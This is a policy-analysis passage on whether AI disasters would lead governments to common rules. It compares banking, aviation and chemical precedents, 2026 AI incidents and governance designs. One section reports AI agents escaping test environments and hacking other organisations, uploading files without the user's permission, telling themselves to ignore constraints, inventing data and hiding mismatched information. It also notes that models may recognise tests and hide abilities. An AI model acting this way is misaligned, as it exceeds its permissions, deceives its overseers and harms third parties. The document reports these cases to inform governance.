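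Even if the forecast is right, disasters may account for little of the chance of a shared baseline in the next decade. The odds from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply about a one-in-three chance of a serious AI-driven disaster by 2035. If half of such disasters led to a common rule, which is probably a generous assumption, the chance of a baseline arising this way would be about one in six, and some of those rules would arrive after 2035. But a smaller shock might be enough, since international banking supervision began in response to a bank failure that killed nobody.

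### What followed eight shocks and one conference

| Shock | Common rule | Time taken | Who drove it | Legal force | How it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herstatt bank fails, 1974 | Agreement on who supervises international banks, 1975 | 15 months | Central banks of ten rich countries | None | Gaps appeared by 1982 |
| Debt crisis, 1982 | Banks must hold 8% capital, 1988 | 6 years | United States and Britain | None until countries wrote it into law | More than 100 countries adopted it, but banks found ways round it |
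| Financial crisis, 2008 | Basel III, 2010 | 27 months | G20 | None until countries wrote it into law | Core widely adopted, later parts unevenly |
| None (post-war planning) | Chicago Convention on aviation, 1944 | – | United States | Treaty, with opt-outs from standards | Almost every country belongs |
| Flight MH370 disappears, 2014 | Airlines must track aircraft, 2015 | 20 months | The UN's aviation agency | Standard, with an opt-out | Applies since 2018 |
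| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018–19 | No comparable rule | – | National regulators | National decisions | Regulators rely less on the American one |
| Seveso dioxin leak, 1976 | European directive, 1982 | 6 years | European Commission | Binding | Stricter versions replaced it |
| Bhopal gas leak, 1984 | Labour treaty on industrial accidents, 1993 | 8½ years | International Labour Organization | Binds only countries that ratify | About 20 have ratified |
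| Chernobyl, 1986 | Treaty on reporting nuclear accidents, 1986 | 5 months | The UN's nuclear agency | Binds only countries that ratify | Most countries with reactors belong |

### Banking: from Herstatt to Basel III

Herstatt was a private bank in Cologne that lost heavily on currency trading. On 26 June 1974 other banks paid it German marks and expected dollars in New York later that day. German regulators closed Herstatt that afternoon, when it was still morning in New York, and the dollars never arrived. Banks in several countries lost money because of a failure their own regulators had no power to prevent.

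By the end of the year, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten had created what became the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors meet. They could act quickly because they already met regularly in Basel. But the committee's first agreement only divided up responsibility for supervising banks' foreign branches and subsidiaries. A common rule on capital took another 13 years.

A bank's capital is its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with $8 million of capital can lend about $267 million if it must hold 3%, but only $100 million if it must hold 8%. A country that raises its requirement alone therefore makes its banks safer but gives their foreign rivals an advantage.

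When Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not service its debts, the nine largest American banks had loans to developing countries worth nearly three times their capital. The US government needed Congress to approve more money for the International Monetary Fund, and many legislators saw this as a rescue for reckless banks. In return, Congress told regulators in 1983 to set minimum capital levels and to encourage other countries to raise theirs. American banks supported raising capital levels abroad because their Japanese competitors held less capital.

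Talks in Basel moved slowly until the United States and Britain agreed on a standard between themselves in January 1987. Ethan Kapstein, in *Governing the Global Economy* (1994), emphasises the pressure this put on other countries. New York and London were the main international banking centres, and foreign banks there faced having to meet a standard their governments had not helped to write. Japan agreed to terms within the year, and the whole committee agreed on the 8% rule in July 1988. Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that American politicians were mainly shifting the cost of their own reforms onto Japanese banks. In both accounts, the debt crisis created the demand for a rule, but market power got the other countries to adopt it.

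Beth Simmons argued in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001) that how financial rules spread depends partly on whether other countries gain by copying the dominant financial centre. Countries gained from adopting its bank capital standard because markets trusted banks that met it. But a country could profit from lax rules on money laundering, so the leading powers had to apply political pressure. Rules that slow down frontier AI look more like rules against money laundering, because a country that skips them may get better models sooner while others share the risk.

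After 2008 the Basel Committee worked much faster because it had a staff and an existing rulebook. In 2009 it admitted new members, including China, India and Brazil. Basel III raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets and added a 2.5% buffer.

Countries then applied it unevenly. The committee itself rated China's rules "compliant" in 2013 and, a year later, America's "largely compliant" and the EU's "materially non-compliant". Countries have diverged more on the last parts of the package, agreed in 2017. The EU began applying most of them in 2025, and Britain put them off until 2027. American regulators proposed a strict version in 2023, then decided to rewrite it after banks campaigned against it.

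China's record on bank capital is encouraging for a shared baseline, since it adopted a mostly Western-designed rule in a sensitive industry and let foreigners review the result. But bank capital is unusually easy to check because supervisors can calculate it from a bank's accounts. No equivalent figure exists for how dangerous an AI model is.

### Aviation: a convention before the crashes

The basic rules of international aviation came from a conference, not a disaster. In November 1944 the United States invited its allies and neutral countries to Chicago to plan postwar air travel, and 52 of them signed a convention. It created what is now the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards. The United States had the most to gain because its manufacturers dominated transport aircraft production, but every country wanted its planes to be able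 to land abroad. Aviation had common rules for 25 years before the Soviet Union, the main rival power, joined in 1970.

A government can opt out of an ICAO standard by notifying the agency, but other countries may then refuse to recognise its aircraft or pilots. After a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island in 1990, killing 73 people, the United States began to check whether foreign governments enforced ICAO's standards, and restricted the airlines of those that didn't. ICAO made its own audits of governments compulsory in 1999.

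Later accidents could lead to specific changes because the agency already existed. Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Investigators never established why, but governments could agree that airlines should not lose track of their planes. In November 2015 ICAO adopted a standard requiring airlines to track aircraft over the oceans at least every 15 minutes.

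The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, had a different effect. Other regulators had mostly relied on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to judge American aircraft. After the second crash, China grounded the plane within a day and the EU the day after that. The FAA followed on 13 March, when nearly all other regulators had already acted. It cleared the plane to fly again in November 2020. Canada and the EU did their own reviews and waited until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights until January 2023, probably partly because of China's trade dispute with Washington.

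After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, regulators had an established forum and little doubt about the technical cause, flight-control software that pushed the plane's nose down. But much of the blame fell on the US regulator, which other countries had trusted and which had let Boeing do much of the certification itself. Other countries responded by checking more for themselves. The rules stayed compatible because regulators demanded mostly the same repairs, but regulators gave up some of the reliance on each other that makes common rules easier to apply.

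AI has a similar weakness. Most frontier developers are American, and other governments depend heavily on whatever testing happens in the United States. If a model passed the American government's classified tests and then caused a disaster, other governments would have good reason to insist on their own tests.

### Chemicals: Seveso and Bhopal

In July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical factory north of Milan and released a cloud containing dioxin over the town of Seveso. Nobody died immediately, but the authorities evacuated more than 700 people and slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. The factory's Swiss owners took more than a week to confirm that the cloud contained dioxin.

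The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the EU, took six years to pass a law in response because every member government had to agree. It could draw on work in Britain, which had been studying major industrial hazards since an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. The directive required companies to identify their hazards, plan for emergencies and inform the authorities, and it required governments to report major accidents to the European Commission. The Commission could take governments to court for not complying with the directive.

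A far worse disaster happened in the Indian city of Bhopal in December 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant killed several thousand people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company. Union Carbide said a worker had sabotaged the plant, while the Indian government blamed the company.

Most of the response to the Bhopal disaster was national. India passed an environmental protection law in 1986. In the same year, after a leak from a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia, Congress gave Americans a right to know which dangerous chemicals local companies held. The Europeans tightened their existing directive. Chemical companies promoted a voluntary code called Responsible Care, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that its American members were not reducing pollution any faster than other firms. The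 international treaty that eventually followed has few members, and neither the United States nor China has joined.

The number of deaths therefore does little to explain which accident led to common rules. The Europeans agreed on a binding law after Seveso because they already had institutions that could make one, while no institution could make one for India and the United States.

### Five conditions, and how AI scores

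The table compares six of the cases, and AI, on five conditions that might separate common rules from separate national reactions.

| Case | Dominant market behind one rule | Prepared text | Existing forum | Agreed blame | Harm across borders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% capital rule | Yes | Yes, after 1987 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Common rule |
| Basel III | Partly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Common rule, unevenly applied |
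| MH370 | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Common rule |
| Seveso | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Little | Common rule in Europe |
| 737 MAX | Yes, but its regulator was at fault | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate decisions |
| Bhopal | No | No | Weak | No | No | Mostly national laws |
| **AI, December 2026** | **Partly** | **Partly** | **Weak** | **No** | **Yes** | **–** |

All four common rules came out of an existing forum, but the 737 MAX case shows that a forum is not enough. Agreement on blame seems less important than expected, since governments agreed on what had to change after MH370 without knowing who or what was responsible. These scores are judgements made after the results were known, and six cases are too few to measure how much each condition contributes.

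*Dominant market.* The United States has most of the leading developers and controls the supply of advanced chips, so it could press its allies to accept a rule much as it pressed Japan in 1987. It could not do the same to China. Japanese banks needed access to the New York market, but Chinese developers have their own models and a large home market, so they can do without American customers even though they would like to have them.

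After a disaster, governments could borrow text from the EU's code of practice and California's law. But negotiators have no single draft comparable to the Anglo-American one of 1987, since Britain's Manchester Compact is still only a list of principles.

AI has many meetings but no existing forum like the Basel Committee, whose members could go home and impose what they had agreed. If the European, British and American bodies that evaluate frontier models agreed on a safety test today, only the EU's AI Office could make developers pass it.

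Governments might not agree on who was to blame for an AI disaster. It could involve a developer, a company that adapted the developer's model, a user and a victim with poor security, all in different countries. Each government would be tempted to blame the foreign parties.

Harm across borders is the condition that AI most clearly meets, since a cyberattack or an engineered pathogen can spread from any country. This gives governments a reason to care about each other's rules, but a country can still gain by being lax while others are careful.

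By these criteria, a serious AI accident would probably lead to quick national laws, and then to a common rule among American allies if the United States wanted one. China would be harder to bring in, because it doesn't face the kind of market pressure that worked on Japan, and there is no forum like the one that helped in aviation.

### Rogue models in the summer of 2026

Some smaller AI incidents have already tested how governments react. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI expected such attacks to become more common as models improved, according to *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company* (Rowe, 2026). The same month, Anthropic said its models had broken into three organisations during testing.

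On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour that it had found while training or evaluating models. *OpenAI flags new incidents of 'concerning' behavior* (Chan, 2026) describes several. An unreleased research model wrote instructions in its notes to ignore its normal constraints. An agent that needed an online source to cite uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user. During training, another model instructed itself to invent missing data, and an agent left itself a reminder to hide information that did not match.

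Unlike the hacks, these six cases apparently harmed nobody. They resembled the near misses that airlines report to regulators, and OpenAI announced a framework for tracking and disclosing them. An analyst quoted by Chan called the framework a step in the right direction, but "internal and voluntary". OpenAI decides what counts as an incident and when to publish it. An aviation regulator can compare reports from many airlines, but a government trying to learn whether other developers' models behave the same way would depend on those developers choosing to disclose it too.

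### The November outages

In November a series of failures affected far more people. Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide. On Friday 13 November the FAA grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours, and airlines cancelled about 12,000 flights that day (Edwards, *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*). The following Monday, customers of Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and other large banks reported problems. United Airlines also had a major system failure that month, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*).

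Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, quickly suggested that AI had caused the outages. "I believe that it's the SI," he told Fox News, using the administration's term for AI, "super intelligence" (Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit*). He was passing on a technology expert's suggestion that AI-written code had overwhelmed older systems. He later told reporters he was 98% certain the outages were not a cyberattack.

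*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports a more specific explanation from a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, who linked the bank outages and the NSA failure to botched repairs of security flaws. AI models now find flaws faster than companies can safely repair them, and some rushed repairs broke the systems they were meant to protect. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to using 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

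The explanation is plausible for the banks and has several sources, including bank executives who reportedly told Congress the same thing. It is less certain for the NSA, because the agency said publicly only that its service had deteriorated during routine maintenance, which is compatible with a bad repair but doesn't confirm one. The evidence is weak for the flights, because Edwards attributes the grounding to instability in the FAA's old equipment. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and his statement of 17 November did not establish a common cause, according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026).

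If this account is right, the bank outages are unusual AI incidents, because no model misbehaved and no criminal used one. Testing models for dangerous abilities before release would have revealed what Anthropic had already announced Mythos could do, but it would not have helped banks install thousands of patches. A more useful rule would govern how developers disclose the flaws their models find and how quickly companies must fix them. It would need to be international, because banks in Frankfurt and Tokyo run much of the same software as banks in New York.

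### What governments did in response

Members of the US House responded to the Hugging Face hack within days, announcing a bill on 23 July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI, and the Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules.

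None of this had become law by early December. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) reports that even narrow attempts to regulate technology have failed in Congress over the years. After the outages, Warner, who is due to chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he wanted a law requiring companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities (Walsh, 2026, *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI*). His proposal may do better in the new Congress, since it is narrower than Sanders's and both parties are worried about rogue models.

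The EU used a law it already had. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but officials found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). Officials asked, among other things, whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. In November the Commission then asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed, Uuk reports.

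The requests have also exposed gaps in the Act. The models broke out during testing, and some lawyers say that the Act's exemption for research puts testing beyond the AI Office's reach. If the AI Office loses that argument, the strictest frontier AI law in force will not cover the kind of accident that has already happened. The Act also doesn't specify exactly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, and OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

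The most ambitious international proposal came from Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney, who suggested a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (2026). The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis and Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board cannot make law. It coordinates national regulators and reviews whether they have kept their promises, which works because finance ministries and central banks can act on its advice. An AI board would provide the missing forum, but it would be much weaker until more members gave their regulators power over developers.

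Carney raised AI with Xi Jinping on 17 November. The Canadian account of their meeting mentions stronger cooperation but no mechanism or timetable (EconoTimes, 2026, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*). On 3 December Canada's AI minister still said that governments needed to set up a board very quickly (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The EU is pursuing a global agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and its technology chief cites the Hugging Face hack as evidence that such incidents cross borders.

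The United States has not moved in the same direction. In September, two months after the hack, Canada and 19 other countries called at the UN for stronger oversight of AI, while Washington was rejecting any push to regulate it (The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026)). Its only joint step with China that directly concerns incidents is the channel Trump and Xi agreed to set up that month. The July hacks may have encouraged that agreement, but the two governments had already discussed AI in May, so it is hard to know how much difference the hacks made.

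It is too early to conclude that these incidents have failed to bring rules together. After Herstatt, central bankers took 15 months to reach a modest agreement on supervision, and 15 months after the Hugging Face disclosure is October 2027. But the early reaction fits the scores above. The EU acted within months because it already had a law and an enforcer. The United States had neither for this purpose and produced bills. Countries that wanted a joint response first had to propose somewhere to negotiate it.

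### If governments blame a rival

The forecast of convergence depends on governments treating a disaster as a shared problem. But they might treat it as an attack, or as proof that a rival's technology is unsafe, which could help create blocs. Suppose criminals in a third country use a Chinese open-weight model to disable American power stations. Washington might blame the developer for publishing the model, while Beijing might blame the criminals and the power companies' poor security. The obvious American response would be to ban Chinese models and press allies to do the same. If China retaliated by forbidding its companies to comply with American investigations, the two countries' rules would be incompatible.

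Covid-19 is the best recent evidence that a disaster may not bring rules together. It harmed every country, and governments already had a forum, the World Health Organization (WHO). But the American government blamed China, accused the WHO of helping to cover up the outbreak and moved to leave the organisation in 2020. Members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and the United States took no part.

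Two Cold War disasters, by contrast, did lead rivals to agree on rules. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board. Moscow insisted that the plane had been spying. Within nine months ICAO's members, including the Soviet Union, had unanimously approved an amendment to the Chicago Convention against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight, although not enough countries had ratified it until 1998. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, which Soviet officials at first concealed, both superpowers signed the treaty on reporting nuclear accidents that September. Negotiators worked quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before.

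Neither treaty required a superpower to give up anything it valued. Promising to warn other countries about fallout, or not to shoot down airliners, did not slow either side's weapons programmes. An AI disaster blamed on a rival could plausibly lead to a similar duty to report incidents, particularly if negotiators had a draft ready. It would be much less likely to lead to common limits on frontier models, because each government would want to be stronger before the next attack.

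The outages of November 2026 came days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) reports that on the eve of the meeting, an analyst still saw room for an AI security hotline between the two countries. By then Warner had said publicly that he saw no sign of foreign interference. If American officials had instead spent that week blaming Chinese hackers for the grounded flights, the two leaders would have found it much harder to announce any agreement on AI, even if investigators later traced the failure to old equipment.

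## What each outcome would mean for preventing catastrophe

To prevent an AI catastrophe, somebody must be able to make developers test dangerous models, stop a release, find out about serious incidents, and check that other countries are doing the same. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that government experts currently see mostly the test results that developers choose to share, so being assured of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A shared baseline, blocs and a patchwork would each give governments different powers to change this dependence.

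### Who could act in each outcome

| Task | Shared baseline | Blocs | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require tests | The United States, China and the EU, each under its own law | The leader of each bloc, for its members | Any country with such a law, for models developed or sold there |
| Stop a dangerous release | The developer's home government, using a common standard | The bloc's leader, but only inside the bloc | The home government, if its law allows. Others can only keep the model off their own markets |
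| Learn of an incident | All the main powers, if they agree to share reports | Governments in the same bloc, and rivals only if they have a hotline | Whichever governments the developer has to notify |
| Check compliance abroad | Other members, if they agree to inspections | The leader checks its allies, while rivals rely on spies | Nobody, as a matter of routine |

The "if" in the baseline column matters because the United States, the EU and China could all require the same test, each check their own developers, and keep the results secret. They would then share a baseline, but no government would know whether the other two were enforcing it properly.

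A developer's home government can sometimes stop a model everywhere. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the American order against two Anthropic models in June 2026 cut off every user because the company could not separate them by nationality at short notice. The cutoff was possible because users reached the models through Anthropic. Whether rules converged or split into blocs, no government could recall an open-weight model after people had downloaded it.

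Common rules would not automatically close a gap in incident reporting. Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions and found that every reporting duty requires one organisation to report on its own activities, and that no jurisdiction has a body whose job is to combine the reports. If three developers in three countries each had an agent that briefly escaped a test environment, each government might see a minor fault, and nobody would notice that the same thing had happened three times.

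### The weakest-link model

A simple way to compare the outcomes is to treat each jurisdiction as a separate source of risk. If jurisdiction *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of causing a catastrophe over some period, then

P(at least one catastrophe) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Three jurisdictions with a 2% risk of catastrophe each have a total risk of 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If two are more careful, with a 1% risk each, and the third is lax, with a 10% risk, the total is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 11.8%. In this illustrative case, extra effort would help most in the lax jurisdiction. Halving its risk would reduce the total to 6.9%, while eliminating the risk in both careful jurisdictions would only reduce it to 10%.

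The name "weakest link" is slightly misleading, because small risks more or less add up. Three jurisdictions at 4% each would give a combined risk of 11.5%, almost the same as in the uneven case. The model therefore supports improving rules wherever the risk is highest, rather than equalising them for its own sake.

It also wrongly assumes that the risks are independent. If a lax rival pressures the two careful jurisdictions to hurry, and the risk in each rises from 1% to 3%, the total risk goes from 11.8% to 15.3%. Other connections lower the total. If one hidden flaw would cause a catastrophe in all three jurisdictions or in none, three risks of 2% give a total of 2%, though the catastrophe would be much larger.

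Counting every country as a link would also be a mistake, because most build no frontier models. Assigning each of 190 countries a 0.1% risk gives a combined risk of 17%, nearly all of it from countries that could not train such a model. Criminals can misuse a model anywhere, but that risk depends heavily on which models the developer's home country allowed it to release.

A shared rule can also be wrong everywhere at once. Suppose each of three jurisdictions has a 2% risk of catastrophe if its safety test works and a 10% risk if the test misses the main danger, and any test has a one-in-ten chance of missing it. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 8.0% with one shared test (0.9 × 5.9% + 0.1 × 27.1%) and 8.2% with three separate tests that fail independently. Sharing a test therefore doesn't raise the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it makes catastrophes in all three jurisdictions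 about five times as likely.

Separate tests help much more when the same model has to pass all of them. If a developer wants to sell one model in all three jurisdictions, and each test has a 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance that three independent tests all miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, compared with 10% for a single shared test.

### Whether an American-Chinese agreement would do most of the work

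The United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China holds about 15%. The UN panel also counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world, so the two countries produced 88% of them.

These figures are the main argument for concentrating on the United States and China. Suppose each has a 5% risk and the rest of the world together has 1%, for a total of 10.7%. An agreement between just those two governments that reduced each one's risk to 1% would cut the total to 3.0%, a reduction of more than two-thirds.

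One objection is that the figures count known supercomputers by location, so they leave out secret ones and don't show who rents the machines. Another is that a small share can still be a lot of computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months. If the world's total grows at that rate, the 10% outside the two countries equals what the whole world had about two and a half years earlier.

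This matters more as training takes less computation. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and better methods cut the computation needed for it by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could reproduce it with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is close to what DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024, and many countries could afford it.

Open-weight models eliminate the delay. The UN panel judges that their developers can do almost nothing to limit misuse, because anyone can retrain a downloaded model for malicious purposes. An agreement that controlled training but let companies publish the trained models would therefore leave much of the risk in place. Restricting publication would probably hurt China more than the United States, since free models are a large part of what China offers other countries.

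If open weights and cheaper training raised the rest of the world's risk from 1% to 5%, the same agreement would still cut the total risk by about half, from 14.3% to 6.9%. A two-country agreement would probably remove most of the danger from the newest abilities, but only for a few years, and only if it covered open release. Governments would have to use those years to prepare defences, such as fixing software flaws and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

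### The case for a shared baseline

A baseline would cover the places where developers build frontier models, and would reduce the pressure to race. An American developer that has to spend two months on safety tests loses less if its Chinese competitors have to do the same. This reduction in pressure matters most for expensive requirements, which a government may be unwilling to impose alone.

The main powers might agree only on weak rules and then treat them as enough. They might also agree on a test that stops working. The UN panel warns that models may recognise a test and can hide their abilities. If every government relied on the same test, a model that had learned to beat it would pass in every country.

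Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on the danger and the duty to test for it, while letting their evaluators use different methods and compare results. This keeps much of the benefit of separate tests, but it requires governments to share findings about their most valuable models. A weak minimum standard is harder to guard against. Countries could legally set stricter rules, but their developers would cite the common rule and object to doing more than their rivals.

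### The case for blocs

Bloc leaders would have real power over their members. The United States can attach security conditions to chip exports, and an ally that depends on those chips will usually accept the conditions. A bloc leader could therefore impose a testing rule on many countries faster than they would adopt one by voluntary agreement.

Fewer parties would also need to negotiate. Twenty governments form 190 pairs that could disagree, while three bloc leaders form only three. The Cold War offers some support. In the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of weapons, and inspectors visited bases in allied countries on both sides.

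But the same rivalry that holds a bloc together gives its leader reasons to hurry and to hide accidents. Several times during the Cold War, a false alarm or a misunderstanding could have started a nuclear war. Dangerous models would also be harder to inspect for than missiles, which could be counted, because a dangerous model is a file that looks much like a harmless one.

Defenders of blocs can answer that the rivalry exists anyway, and that blocs at least make clear who has to negotiate. That is partly right, but safety in a divided world would then depend almost entirely on agreements between the blocs' leaders, since strict rules inside an American bloc would do nothing about an unsafe model in a Chinese one.

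### The case for a patchwork

Nobody yet knows which AI safety rules work best, and having different rules lets countries find out. If one country requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and another allows 15 days, regulators can compare the speed and quality of the reports. A mistake in one country's law also doesn't affect the others, and a model sold in several markets may face different tests in each.

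This sort of learning is poorly suited to preventing catastrophes. A government can compare two rules on chatbot labels after a year, but it can't wait to see which of two rules on pathogens fails to prevent a pandemic. Regulators could learn from near misses instead, if they had the data. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

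The bigger objection is that a patchwork doesn't ensure good rules where they matter most. Thirty countries could have excellent laws while the two with most of the computing power had none. The best reply is that a strict rule in a large market also applies to foreign developers who sell there, and that missing rules in most countries do little harm because those countries build no frontier models. That reply works for models on sale, but not for models a developer uses only internally.

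Testing a model in several countries also protects people only if failing a test in one country has consequences in the others. If Brazil's regulator finds that a model helps with bioweapons and bans it, the model remains available everywhere else until other governments act on the finding. A patchwork would be much safer if regulators had a duty to warn each other.

### Certifying countries and limiting trade with the rest

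One design would use trade to spread minimum rules without waiting for every country to agree. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. It would work as follows:

1. The founding members agree on minimum standards for advanced civilian AI.
2. Each country's own regulator applies them, for example by licensing frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
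3. The organisation audits whether the country has adopted the standards and can enforce them.
4. Members refuse to import products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export chips and other inputs to them.

The proposal borrows from aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering rules, under which international bodies audit governments and other countries restrict business with any country that falls short. National regulators would deal with the developers, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to steal secrets. The organisation could monitor companies directly for small countries that asked it to.

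Members could also make applying the trade limits a condition of certification. Governments usually struggle to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because each would rather leave the burden to others. Under this condition, a member that kept trading with an uncertified country would risk losing its own certificate.

The system depends on large markets taking part. Suppose a government would gain 10 by ignoring the standards, auditors have a 30% chance of catching it, and it would lose 50 if shut out of the members' markets. Its expected loss is 15, so it complies. If a large member leaves and exclusion now costs only 25, the expected loss falls to 7.5, which is less than the gain from cheating. Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a key state could set off a chain of departures. They also note that the great powers' interests are further apart on AI than on nuclear power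 or aviation.

The United States and China would each have to let an outside body judge its regulators, and both would have to limit trade with countries whose regulators failed. Without China, the scheme would begin as a Western club and might become a lasting bloc. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group and expanding, but China would have less reason to join later if it had developed its own suppliers and customers by then.

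Events since 2023 have made some parts of the design look harder to carry out. Engineers now use AI to write software and design products in most industries, so a customs officer could rarely tell whether an uncertified model had contributed to a car or a phone. On the export side, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chip controls depend on governments being able to verify who uses a chip, detect smuggling through third countries and block access through the cloud, but don't provide any of these abilities.

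Keeping the rules limited to civilian AI is also harder when armed forces and businesses use the same models. Tanner and colleagues report that a June 2026 presidential memorandum orders American agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. A government could exempt a frontier model from certification by calling it military.

Other parts of the design have gained support. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But Trump told the UN General Assembly the same month that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN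 General Assembly*, 2026). A trade-backed certificate cannot do much while the United States, which has three-quarters of the computing power, refuses to take part.

### Narrow red lines with verification

A red line is a ban on a specific use or ability of AI, such as a ban on releasing a model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. Countries could agree on a few red lines and keep different rules on everything else. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which researchers and campaigners launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach a political agreement on verifiable bans by the end of 2026.

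Existing national laws give negotiators little to copy. Schwab and colleagues found 127 AI prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, of which 90 ban a use, 24 ban an ability and 13 ban an outcome. An evaluator can test for an ability before release, but police can act on a forbidden use only after somebody has tried it. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, none concerns offensive cyber abilities, and none sets a level of ability at which the ban takes effect.

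The count somewhat exaggerates the gap. It leaves out the United States, China and military law, and most countries already ban biological weapons whether or not anyone uses AI to make them. But those laws apply to the person who makes the weapon, while a red line on models would have to apply to the model's developer.

Most of the prohibitions also lack a way to detect a breach. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 include no method for doing so, and 56% of all the prohibitions don't specify who would do it. To verify compliance in the bioweapons example, governments would need to agree on a test and a failing score, have evaluators independent of the developer run the test before release, and let an international body audit the evaluators. They would also need to know that nobody was training a large model in secret.

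Organisations such as METR and Apollo Research already test frontier models before release, but developers grant them access voluntarily and often for days rather than weeks. Researchers are also working on ways to confirm how much computation a training run used without revealing the model. These computation checks could help enforce a limit on large training runs, but they would not show what a model can do.

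Red lines would require the great powers to give up less than certification would, since they need no trade limits and cover only a few dangers. The powers would still have to let someone outside the developer examine their best models. If Washington and Beijing refused foreign evaluators, each could test its own developers' models and send the other a summary of the results. Neither could be sure the other was honest, but an intelligence agency with access to the released model could repeat some of the tests.

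Support has grown mainly among people and governments that do not control frontier developers. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for common safety limits and independent verification in September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, speaking at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight and more openness about near misses. His deadline is almost a year after the Global Call's, which the world is about to miss.

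A country without a frontier developer gives up little by supporting a red line, so a long list of such supporters is weak evidence that the line will hold. If the United States and China agreed on a single test with a failing score, that would be much stronger evidence, even if no other country signed. Talks between the two governments have not yet produced such an agreement.
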